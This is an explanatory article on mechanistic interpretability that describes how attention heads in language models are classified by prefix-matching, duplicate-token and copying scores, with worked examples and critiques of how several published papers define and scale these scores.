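# Diagnostic scores for classifying attention heads in large language models, and where they mislead

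## Attention heads and the labels given to them

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, have named many of them after what they appear to do, such as previous-token heads, induction heads, duplicate-token heads and copy-suppression heads. Most of these names are based on a diagnostic score, a single number that a short program computes from a head's attention, output or weights. The scores are quick to compute and often informative, but they can also mislead. Understanding how requires some knowledge of the parts of a head.

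### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, and every layer adds more vectors to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. A later layer can use an earlier layer's results only because the earlier layer added them to the stream.

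Each layer consists of an attention block, in which several heads work in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Software usually computes all the heads of a layer in one large matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues showed that the result equals a sum in which each head independently adds its own vector to the stream. Scoring a head by itself would make little sense without this additivity. Heads are labeled by layer and head number, counting from 0, so L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10.

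The unembedding is a matrix applied after the last layer, with one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final residual stream at a position by this matrix gives one number per token, called the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change these probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

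Because the final residual stream is a sum that includes each head's output, a researcher can multiply one head's output by the unembedding to find how much that head adds directly to each logit. This is the head's direct effect. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the method direct logit attribution. The direct effect leaves out whatever the head does by changing the input of later layers.

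Ablation replaces a head's output during a run with zero (zero ablation) or with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), and measures how the model's predictions change. The change also reflects the head's influence on later layers, although those layers sometimes compensate for the loss (self-repair).

### Where a head attends and what it writes

At each position a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones. These weights are its attention pattern. Write x(i) for the residual stream at position i, as a row vector. The head first computes a raw score for every position j up to i:

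s(i, j) = x(i) W_Q W_Kᵀ x(j)ᵀ / √d

Here W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, which produce the "query" of the current position and the "key" of the earlier one, and d is the head's internal dimension. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, so that the weights A(i, j) are positive and sum to 1. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 over three positions become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds up information from all these positions in proportion to the weights:

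output(i) = Σ A(i, j) x(j) W_V W_O, summed over j ≤ i

W_V and W_O, for "value" and "output", are two more learned matrices. They appear only in the second formula, which depends on W_Q and W_K only through the finished attention weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore divide a head into two parts. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what it writes once it attends there.

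Elhage and colleagues found that this division causes systematic errors in some heads of one-layer models. For example, a head might attend from "in" and "at" back to an earlier "keep" and raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". This helps the model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV circuit receives only the attended word, "keep", not the word the head attends from.

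Attention weights can also mislead because they must sum to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no position matches. In that case, many heads put their attention on a default token, often the first in the text, where the value vector is small. A plot of the attention pattern then shows a weight close to 1 at a position from which the head moves almost no information. Elhage and colleagues correct for this in their plots by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector.

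### How two heads produce induction

The best-known label belongs to a pair of heads in different layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins to repeat itself: "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A good prediction for the next token is "sat", which the model can find in two steps.

In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the current position. Each position then carries a mark of its predecessor next to its own content:

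| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | (none) |
| 2 | cat | The |
| 3 | sat | cat |
| 4 | on | sat |
| 5 | the | on |
| 6 | mat | the |
| 7 | . | mat |
| 8 | The | . |
| 9 | cat | The |

In a later layer, the induction head at position 9 forms its query from the current token, "cat". Its keys come from the marks, not from the tokens themselves. Only position 3 has the mark "cat", so the head attends to the token there, "sat". Its OV circuit copies that token, raising the logit of "sat". If the model outputs "sat", the same procedure at position 10 leads to "on", and so on. Because the head attends to the token *after* the earlier "cat" and not to the earlier "cat" itself, a score that confuses the two positions measures a different kind of head.

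One layer is not enough for this because a raw attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, and in the first layer the stream at position 3 contains no information about the token at position 2. Olsson and colleagues tested this by altering the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key, which supplies the missing information without a second head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, meaning their predictions kept improving as the text got longer, whereas ordinary one-layer models develop hardly any.

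A more direct check also supports the account, though not completely. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in two-layer models without MLP blocks, which are about the simplest models that can have an induction head. He and his colleagues replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the increase in loss (the model's prediction error) from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches avoided about 65%, and allowing for matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The textbook description therefore did not account for roughly a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributed.

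Induction heads can also produce the same behaviour by using positions instead of marks. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. At position 9, an earlier head attends to the previous "cat" and copies its *position*, 2, into the residual stream at position 9. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 3. This works only in models that add positional information to the residual stream, so it doesn't work in models with rotary position encoding, which applies position inside the attention computation.

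### A definition by behaviour

Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads by analysing the weights of a small model. In a follow-up paper, Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the term had remained vague and referred to a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They needed a definition that would also work in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so they based it on what a head does when a block of random tokens occurs two or more times in a row. The head must show prefix matching, which means that it attends from the current token back to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. It must also show copying, which means that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

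They preferred a criterion based on behaviour because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP blocks, while a test on inputs only requires running the model. In a model made only of attention blocks, one can multiply matrices together to get a table of how each token affects each logit. An MLP block applies a nonlinear function in the middle, so the matrices can't be multiplied through it. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the behavioural criterion to the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onward.

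The test uses random tokens to rule out heads that attend to an earlier word simply because it would fit well next. In ordinary prose, copying that word would often be right. Random tokens have no plausible continuations, so a head that succeeds must be using the repetition.

The definition's limitations can be easy to miss because it is so simple. It covers both mechanisms described above without distinguishing them. It also doesn't specify what else a head does. Olsson and colleagues show one head that passes the test and also matches words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. They found a continuum of measurements, with a clear subset of heads far above chance, but the definition sets no threshold, so researchers have to choose one.

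A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes such heads in GPT-2 small, where they signal that a name has already appeared in the sentence. A copy-suppression head attends to a context token that the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit.

### Why researchers score heads, and what they want to know

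Nobody inspects all of these heads by hand. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Groups of four heads share key and value weights to save memory, but each head has its own queries and attention pattern. A 100-token prompt produces 5,050 attention weights per head, or more than five million across the model. The parameters are no easier to survey, because with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a full table of how each attended token changes each logit would have about 16 billion entries for a single head. The largest model in the family has 16,128 heads.

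Ablating every head in turn takes a lot of compute. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations over the course of training, each on 10,000 examples of text, and did so only for their small models. A few short runs are enough to compute an attention score for every head, so scores are a sensible way to choose which heads to study more closely. Researchers often use scores for more than this, and a label such as "induction head" can be taken to answer three separate questions.

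A head's attention pattern, produced by its QK circuit, shows what the head attends to on a given input, but not what the head outputs. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend just as induction heads do but lower the logit of the attended token.

The OV circuit determines what a head writes, and the direct effect measures only the part of that output that reaches the logits without passing through later layers. The rest of the output can be the part that matters. In the name-predicting circuit of *Interpretability in the Wild*, induction heads attend in the standard way from the second mention of a name to the token after its first mention. Other heads then use their output to detect that the name is a repeat and to locate its first mention, so the induction heads contribute to the task without predicting the next token themselves.

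A head's attention and output cannot show whether the model depends on it, since another head may do the same work, or the behaviour may matter little on ordinary text. Testing this takes an intervention, such as ablation, and a stated behaviour to measure. Olsson and colleagues found two awkward cases in their six-layer models. In the model with MLP blocks, ablating one induction head shifted their measure of in-context learning in the opposite direction from the usual one. In the model without them, ablating a head that was not an induction head had much the same effect as ablating an induction head, and they could not say what the head was.

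## Scores from attention patterns: prefix matching and duplicate tokens

The scores that take the least compute use only the attention pattern. A researcher runs the model on repeated random tokens and averages the attention weights at the positions where a head of the given type should attend.

Suppose the input has a start token at position 0, one copy of an N-token block at positions 1 to N, and another copy at positions N + 1 to 2N. A token at position i in the second copy has its earlier occurrence at position j = i − N. With A(i, k) for the weight with which position i attends to position k, three common scores are:

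prefix-matching score = average of A(i, j + 1)

duplicate-token score = average of A(i, j)

previous-token score = average of A(i, i − 1)

Each average runs over the N positions of the second copy. All three scores lie between 0 and 1, and they differ only in which weight they take from each row of the attention matrix.

### A worked example

In this example, the input is a start token followed by "a b c a b c", so N = 3. The weights below are invented. Each row shows how one position divides its attention among itself and earlier positions.

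| From | start (0) | a (1) | b (2) | c (3) | a (4) | b (5) | c (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start (0) | 1.00 | | | | | | |
| a (1) | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | | | |
| b (2) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | | | | |
| c (3) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | | |
| a (4) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | | |
| b (5) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| c (6) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

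The "a" at position 4 first occurred at position 1, and the next token after that occurrence is the "b" at position 2, which receives a weight of 0.60. The target for the "b" at position 5 is the "c" at position 3, which receives 0.70. The target for the "c" at position 6 is the "a" at position 4, which follows the first "c" and opens the second copy. It receives 0.50. The prefix-matching score is the average of these weights, (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.60.

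The duplicate-token score averages the weights at positions 1, 2 and 3 from the same rows, which gives (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.07. The previous-token score averages the weights at positions 3, 4 and 5, which gives (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.08.

A head that spreads its attention evenly is a useful baseline. Position 4 can attend to five positions, position 5 to six and position 6 to seven, so this head gets (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) / 3 = 0.17 on all three scores. The invented head is well above this on prefix matching and below it on the other two. The baseline falls quickly as blocks get longer, and for two copies of N tokens it is about 0.69 / N, or 0.007 for a block of 100.

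The previous-token score doesn't need a repeated block, and researchers usually compute it on other inputs. Olsson and colleagues average it over all positions in a text from the training distribution. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and takes only the attention weight from the last token to the one before it. The choice of positions matters on a very short input. Averaging over positions 1 to 6 in the matrix above gives a previous-token score of 0.21 instead of 0.08, because the token before position 1 is the start token, which this head attends to when there is no match.

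### What duplicate-token heads do

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small that help with indirect-object identification. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store ..." with the name of the recipient, "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave a higher logit to the recipient's name than to the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

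A model can solve the task by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. The paper describes a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. At the second "Mary", the duplicate-token heads attend mainly to the first "Mary" and write its position into the residual stream, which marks the name as a repeat. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, the repeated name) attend to the second "Mary" and read this information. Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "Mary" and more to "John". The name-mover heads copy the name they attend to, so "John" gets the higher logit.

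If each word and the comma counts as one token, the first "Mary" is at position 4 and the second at position 10. From position 10, a duplicate-token head attends to "Mary" at position 4, an induction head to "went" at position 5, and a previous-token head to the comma at position 9. The circuit's induction heads also help mark the name as a repeat, so heads with different scores can have much the same function in a task.

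A duplicate-token head can also be one of the two heads in an induction mechanism. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) identifies the earlier head in position-based induction, which copies a position, as a duplicate-token head. Ablating a head with a high duplicate-token score may therefore damage induction too.

### One position off

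The target position is easy to get wrong when describing or programming these scores, and a mistake can change the result greatly. In the matrix above, the prefix-matching score is 0.60 with the correct target, j + 1. Using j by mistake gives 0.07, which is the duplicate-token score. Using j − 1 gives (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.10, mostly from attention to the start token.

The paper that most researchers cite for the definition contains this mistake in its wording. In its current version, Olsson and colleagues define prefix matching as attention to previous tokens "that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens". For the "b" at position 5 of the example, this literally means the "a" at position 1, or j − 1, because the earlier "b" followed it. In the next sentence, however, they explain that the head attends to the token that induction would predict next, which is the "c" at position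 3, or j + 1. They repeat the mistake in the appendix, where they describe the score as attention to the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats.

A correction introduced the error. According to the paper's change log, the original text referred to tokens "preceded by the current token", which was right because "b" comes before "c". In September 2022 the authors marked this wording as incorrect and replaced it with wording that reverses the order.

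The measurement was very probably sound. The captions to the paper's plots describe the score as attention to the token that an induction head should attend to, where the prefix matches the present context. Olsson and colleagues also compared the score, in their small models without MLP blocks, with a second measure computed from the weights. This measure captures how strongly a head matches the current token against the information that previous-token heads write, and a head that does this attends to j + 1. The two measures correlated well, which would be hard to explain if the attention score had used j − 1. The error therefore seems to be in the wording, but anyone who writes code from the definition alone will reproduce it.

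It is less clear what Hoogland and colleagues measured. They trained a small two-layer language model and tracked its heads during training. They credit their prefix-matching score to Olsson and colleagues but describe it as attention from the second occurrence of a token [A] back to the first, at position j, and they repeat this when describing their procedure. They generated 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens, placed [A] once in each half, and put a token [B] directly after the first [A]. The [B] would have no purpose if the score used attention to the first [A], which suggests that they meant to measure attention to [B].

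In their results, the score rose in two second-layer heads at about the time the model's in-context learning improved, after previous-token heads had begun to form in the first layer. This is also what one would expect of induction heads measured at j + 1.

It isn't proof, though, because an induction head can also give higher scores to nearby positions. Li and colleagues measured this for L5H1, the head with the highest prefix-matching score in GPT-2 small. They averaged its raw (pre-softmax) attention scores at each position from five before the earlier occurrence to five after it. The scores were higher within two positions of the earlier occurrence than four or more positions away, and higher after it than before it. The softmax exaggerates differences between raw scores, so the attention weights will show much less of this spread. Still, a score computed at j could rise somewhat as an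 induction head forms, and it's unclear from the published description which position Hoogland and colleagues measured.

The plot that Li and colleagues used is also a good way to catch such errors. It takes no extra model runs and shows whether a head's attention peaks at the earlier occurrence or one token after it.

### How averaging changes the scale

With two copies of the block, each token in the second copy has exactly one match. With more copies, tokens have several matches, and the highest possible score depends on how the researcher combines them.

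Suppose the block occurs four times. Each token in the second copy has one earlier occurrence, each token in the third has two, and each token in the fourth has three. The attention matrix then contains N + 2N + 3N = 6N matching entries, spread over 3N rows. The weights in each row sum to 1, so the matching entries total at most 3N, and their plain average can't exceed 0.5 even for a perfect head. If the researcher instead adds up the matching weights in each row before averaging over rows, a perfect head scores 1. Averaging the matching weights within each row, and then over rows, gives a maximum of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.61.

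These ceilings hold however the head divides its attention among the matches. For example, a token in the fourth copy that gives 0.30 of its attention to each of its three matches contributes 0.90 under one rule and 0.30 under another, even though nearly all of its attention is on the matches.

Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 random tokens four times after a start token. Taken literally, their method averages all matching attention entries, so the score cannot exceed 0.5. Their captions instead describe the average fraction of a head's attention that goes to the expected token, which could reach 1.

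Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, repeat 50 random tokens four times and describe their score as the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats. This correctly puts the target at j + 1, but a score computed as described again could not exceed 0.5, or 0.61 if they averaged within rows first. Yet they report scores of up to 0.98 for heads in Llama-3-8B.

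Their calculation must therefore differ from the literal description. Either adding up the matches in each row or using only the most recent match would allow a score of 0.98, but the two rules can give very different scores. A head that always attends to the first copy would score 1 if the matches are added up, but only 1/3 if just the most recent one counts, because the first copy is the most recent match only for tokens in the second copy.

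The denominator can also distort the score with just two copies. Li and colleagues use a start token followed by two copies of 100 common words, and divide the attention on matching positions by all the attention in the prompt. Each of the prompt's 201 rows contains one unit of attention, but only the 100 rows of the second copy can have a match. The maximum score is therefore 100/201, or just under 0.5, although they write that an ideal head would score 1. The other rows lower the score even when a head behaves exactly as an induction head should. In the first copy, L5H1 attends mostly to the start token because there is nothing yet to match. For the invented matrix, this formula gives 1.80 / 7 = 0.26 instead of 0.60.

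*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest definition. The input is two copies of a sequence of 1,000 common tokens, and the formula explicitly sets the target to j + 1. The average leaves out the last token of the second copy, which makes no practical difference at this length.

| Recipe | Input | Target as worded | Perfect head | Even attention |
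|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 tokens, four times | j − 1 | 0.5, or 1 if summed | 0.015, or 0.031 if summed |
| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 tokens, four times | j + 1 | 0.5, or 1 if summed | 0.008, or 0.016 if summed |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 tokens, twice | j + 1 | 1 | 0.0007 |
| Li and colleagues | 100 tokens, twice | j + 1 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Hoogland and colleagues | 128 tokens, one of them repeated | j | 1 | 0.011 |

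"Summed" in the table means adding up the matches in each row before averaging. The last column assumes equal attention to every available position. A score means little without the test sequence and scoring method used to produce it. If the matches are summed, a score of 0.3 is about 19 times the even-attention level for four copies of a 50-token sequence, and it is more than 400 times that level for two copies of a 1,000-token sequence. Even attention is also only one possible baseline. A head that always attends to the previous token scores close to zero on prefix matching, so a score below the even-attention level doesn't mean that a head avoids matches.

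The inputs also differ in how much context repeats, which the ceilings don't capture. When a whole block repeats, the tokens before the current one also match those before its earlier occurrence, except at the start of a copy. In the sequences of Hoogland and colleagues, only [A] repeats and the tokens around it are random. A head that needs two or more matching tokens in a row before it attends to the continuation could score highly on a repeated block and poorly on their test.

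Even the clearest formula doesn't guarantee comparable scores. Bajaj and colleagues report a mean induction score of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and means between 0.26 and 0.54 across the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. They write that most heads have similar scores. Under their formula, a mean of 0.34 would imply that the average head in Llama-3.1-8B puts about a third of its attention on one position out of more than a thousand, almost 500 times what that position would get if attention were spread evenly. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more.

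The difference in inputs is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but an unreported rescaling of the scores might. If the rescaling kept the heads in the same order, it would not affect experiments that use the scores only to pick the top heads, but the values can't be compared with those in other papers.

### What attention weights leave out

All of these scores ignore the length of the value vectors. Value-weighted attention, the correction that Elhage and colleagues use in their plots, multiplies each weight by ℓ(k), the length of the value vector at position k. Dividing by the total for the row turns the result into a share:

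weighted share of position k = A(i, k) ℓ(k) / Σ A(i, m) ℓ(m), summed over m ≤ i

The weighted prefix-matching score is the average of this share at position j + 1. If the start token's value vector in the worked example is a tenth as long as the others, the three shares are 0.73, 0.77 and 0.58, and the score rises from 0.60 to 0.69.

The correction can be much larger for a head that keeps most of its attention on the first token. For example, a head might give 0.90 of its attention to the start token and 0.10 to the correct match, with a start-token value vector only a fiftieth as long as the one at the match. Its ordinary score is 0.10, but most of what it moves comes from the match, so its weighted score is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.018) = 0.85.

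The ordinary score can also overstate a match's contribution. A head could give 0.90 of its attention to a match with a short value vector and 0.10 to another token whose value vector is ten times as long. Its ordinary score would be 0.90, but the match would account for less than half of the total when attention is weighted by value-vector length.

Some heads rest their attention on the first token, which is another reason to begin the test input with a start token. Olsson and colleagues note that without one, some heads that did prefix matching on real data would get anomalously low scores on the random test sequences. Omitting it can also inflate the duplicate-token score. If the text opens with the repeated block, a head resting on the first token appears to attend to a duplicate at the start of each later copy. This affects only one token per copy, so with a block of 25 tokens it adds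 at most 0.04 to the score.

Because the value-weighted share is divided by the row total, a head that writes almost nothing at any position can still score close to 1. Without the division, the score depends on the scale of the model's internal vectors, which makes models hard to compare. Measuring the length of each value vector after multiplying it by W_O is slightly more accurate, since the head adds the resulting vector to the residual stream.

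Adjusting the score for length cannot show how the head affects the logits. Crosbie and Shutova argue that prefix matching is enough to select induction heads, because high scores are specific to these heads, while many less relevant heads also copy. They acknowledge that the score is a proxy and that confirming a true induction head requires studying its mechanism. Their argument holds as long as the heads that attend to the match also copy it. A head that attends to the match and lowers the matched token's logit would get the same prefix-matching score as a head that copies it, with or without value weighting.

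## Copying scores measured from a head's output

Researchers use a copying score to test whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Most compute it from the head's output, but several different measurements go by this name, and they can give conflicting results for the same head.

### The copying evaluator, step by step

Olsson and colleagues compute their score as follows:

1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and run the model on them.
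2. Multiply the head's output by the unembedding to get its direct effect on every logit.
3. Subtract the mean of these effects.
4. Set all negative values to zero. This operation is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit).
5. Divide the attended token's value by the total for all tokens.
6. Rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, and average over 10 sequences.

Step 3 removes anything the head adds to every logit equally, since this has no effect on the probabilities.

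Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, "cat", "sat", "mat" and "on", and the head attends to "sat". The head's output changes the four tokens' logits by 1, 6, 4 and 1. The mean is 3, so step 3 gives −2, 3, 1 and −2, and step 4 leaves 0, 3, 1 and 0. The attended token's share of the total is 3/4, or 0.75. Rescaling gives 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5.

Olsson and colleagues instead write that the ratio runs from 0, for a head that raises only other tokens, to 0.5, for a head that raises only the attended one, but a share of the total would reach 1. Their range would be right if they divided the attended token's value by the sum of that value and the total, which counts the attended token twice. In the example, this gives 3 / (3 + 4) = 3/7, which rescales to 4 × 3/7 − 1 = 0.71 instead of 0.5. The score then crosses zero at a share of one third instead of one half, so heads with shares between the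 two would count as copying only under this formula. Applying the rescaling for the smaller range to the plain share would give a perfect head a score of 3.

The description also doesn't specify whether "all tokens in this sample" means the 25 tokens in the sequence or the whole vocabulary, or which token counts as attended when a head divides its attention.

Divided attention can lower the score a lot. Olsson and colleagues treat copying as a property of the OV circuit, but a head's output also depends on its attention pattern. A head with a perfect copying circuit that spreads its attention evenly over ten different tokens raises all ten logits equally. Each token's share is then 0.1, which gives a score of −0.8.

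This is more of a concern because the test sequence, unlike the one for prefix matching, contains no repetition. An induction head has nothing to match, so the evaluator measures what the head writes when it attends to its default position. That position is likely to hold an ordinary random token, since Olsson and colleagues mistakenly omitted the start token.

### What the ReLU hides

Because of the ReLU, the evaluator counts only the logits that a head raises and ignores the size of every decrease, so two very different heads can get the same score. The table shows the head from the example and two others, all attending to "sat", with effects listed in the order "cat", "sat", "mat", "on".

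| What the head does | Direct effects | Mean subtracted | After ReLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly raises "sat" | 1, 6, 4, 1 | −2, 3, 1, −2 | 0, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Only lowers "sat" | 0, −4, 0, 0 | 1, −3, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Only raises "mat" | 0, 0, 4, 0 | −1, −1, 3, −1 | 0, 0, 3, 0 | −1 |

The difference between the last two heads is even clearer with a realistic vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, changing one logit by 4 barely moves the mean. The head that lowers "sat" leaves it 4 below the mean, while the head that raises "mat" leaves "sat" almost at the mean. Both heads still score −1, but the values from step 3 distinguish them, so it makes sense to report the attended token's mean-subtracted effect, with its sign, alongside the score.

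A head that raises tokens other than the one it attends to may still be responding to that token. Successor heads, for example, attend to an item in an ordered series and raise the logit of the next one, such as "May" after "April". A perfect successor head could get a copying score of −1, the same as a head that suppresses the attended token. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tests for successor heads with numbers, weekdays and months, and scores each head by the proportion of items for which it raises the correct successor more than any other item in the set. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) also uses a successor score based on what a head's OV matrix writes.

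A head whose output has nothing to do with the token it attends to is expected to have a negative copying score, not a score of zero. The attended token's expected share of the total increase is one divided by the number of tokens counted. That share is 1/4 in the example, which gives a score of −0.5, and 1/25 if the total covers only the test sequence, which gives −0.92. Over a whole vocabulary, the score is almost exactly −1. A head that gives the attended token 20% of the total increase, five times the chance level for 25 tokens, still scores −0.6. A positive score is therefore strong evidence that a head copies, but a negative score is consistent with anything from weak copying to suppression.

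The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the first head in the table had an output a hundredth as large, it would still score 0.5 but would hardly change the prediction.

Despite these problems, the evaluator's scores are informative. Olsson and colleagues found that heads that do prefix matching were more likely to have positive copying scores, most clearly among those with the highest prefix-matching scores. In small models without MLP blocks, the copying score also correlated well with the OV eigenvalue score, which is computed from the weights. Li and colleagues call that eigenvalue score the "copying score", so two papers can report different quantities under the same name.

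### The name-mover copy score

*Interpretability in the Wild* uses "copy score" for a third quantity, which tests whether the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small copy names in general. The researchers took the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP block, and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix. This simulates a head that attends only to the name, so the score doesn't depend on the head's actual attention pattern. They then converted the result to logits with the unembedding and the final layer norm. The copy score is the proportion of 1,000 samples in which that name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

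The three name-mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, all scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers also ran the test with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, so that the tokens whose logits a head lowers most rank highest. The two negative name-mover heads, L10H7 and L11H10, scored 98% on this version, compared with 12% for an average head. The reversed test therefore detects heads that suppress tokens, which Olsson and colleagues' evaluator doesn't separate from other low-scoring heads.

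The average head's score shows that the test isn't specific to the heads in the circuit. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so two heads that score 98% add only 1.4 percentage points to the mean. If 12% is the mean over all heads, most of it comes from other heads that would also lower the logit of a name if they attended to it. The test doesn't measure whether these heads ever attend to names.

The input is also somewhat artificial, because in a normal run eight more layers add their output to the residual stream after the first MLP block and before L9H9 reads it. A head might copy names better or worse from the early version of the stream than from the one it actually receives.

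The researchers therefore also checked the name-mover heads on real sentences. They plotted how much attention each head gave to a name against how strongly its output pointed towards that name's unembedding vector, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. This complements the copy score because it links what the head writes to how much it attends.

Tigges and colleagues applied the same copy score to Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. They classified a head as a name mover if its score was above 10%, a threshold that even an average head in GPT-2 small might pass. But they first selected heads by their direct effect on the name-predicting task and used the copy score only to classify them, which makes the low threshold less of a problem. They acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that applying the same one at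 every checkpoint still allows a fair comparison over training.

### The effect on the correct next token

Researchers can also measure directly how much a head raises the logit of the correct next token on a repeated sequence, without scoring attention and copying separately. *Interpretability in the Wild* used 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, and took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vector of the correct next token.

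The researchers wanted to check L5H5 and L6H9, which they had already identified as induction heads in the name-predicting circuit. Both heads were among the five with the highest induction scores and among the 20 that contributed most to the correct next token. The researchers took this as confirmation that the two heads copy.

The second result needs some care, partly because twenty heads are about 14% of the model. The ranking also uses absolute values, so heads that strongly lower the correct token's logit rank highly too, and the sign of each contribution has to be checked separately. The dot product includes any amount a head adds equally to every logit, because the measure as described doesn't subtract the mean.

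Heads with other labels also scored high on this test. Most name-mover heads wrote towards the correct next token, as did most backup name-mover heads, which take over when the regular ones are ablated. The negative name-mover heads wrote against it. The post *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that L5H5, L6H9, L9H6 and L9H9 are all in the top 10% on both prefix matching and copying. All four count as induction heads by the behavioural definition. In the name-predicting circuit, however, L5H5 and L6H9 help mark the repeated name, while L9H6 and L9H9 copy the other name to the output.

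### One head with four results

These measures can diverge widely, as in the case of a hypothetical head that always attends to the previous token. Relative to the mean change across all tokens, its output raises the attended token's logit by 2, raises the logits of four related tokens (such as plural and capitalised forms) by 1.5 each, and slightly lowers all other logits.

If the copying evaluator counts the whole vocabulary, the attended token's share is 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25, so the score is −0.5. If it counts only the 25 tokens in the sequence, the related forms will almost certainly be absent, so the score is 1. In the name-mover test, the name always has the highest logit, so the copy score is 100%. On a repeated sequence, the head attends to the wrong position and hardly affects the correct next token.

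| Measure | Input | Where the head attends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying evaluator, whole vocabulary | 25 random tokens | Previous token | −0.5 |
| Copying evaluator, sequence only | 25 random tokens | Previous token | 1 |
| Name-mover copy score | Names | The name, by construction | 100% |
| Effect on correct next token | Repeated random tokens | Previous token | About 0 |

These results are all correct. The head's OV circuit copies, somewhat imprecisely, but its QK circuit never finds the match. If the head gave 0.8 of its attention to the match, it would raise the correct next token by about 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, while its name-mover copy score would stay at 100%.

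### Effects that pass through later layers

These measures count only direct effects, so they can miss a head's main contribution. L5H5 and L6H9, for example, contribute to the name-predicting task through the S-inhibition heads.

*Interpretability in the Wild* tested what information the circuit takes from L5H5, L6H9 and similar heads by patching, which means replacing a head's output with its output from a different sentence. Patching the S-inhibition heads reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Patching the induction and duplicate-token heads together caused at least 88% of that reduction when the replacement outputs came from sentences with altered position information, but less than 8% when they came from sentences with different names in the same positions. The circuit thus uses these heads almost entirely for information about a name's position, which a copying score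 doesn't measure.

The same paper measured each head's direct effect on the model's choice of name and found large effects in only five heads, all in the last three of the 12 layers, although the full circuit has 26 heads. Even this measurement was broader than a copying score, because it included effects that pass through later MLP blocks and excluded only those that pass through other heads.

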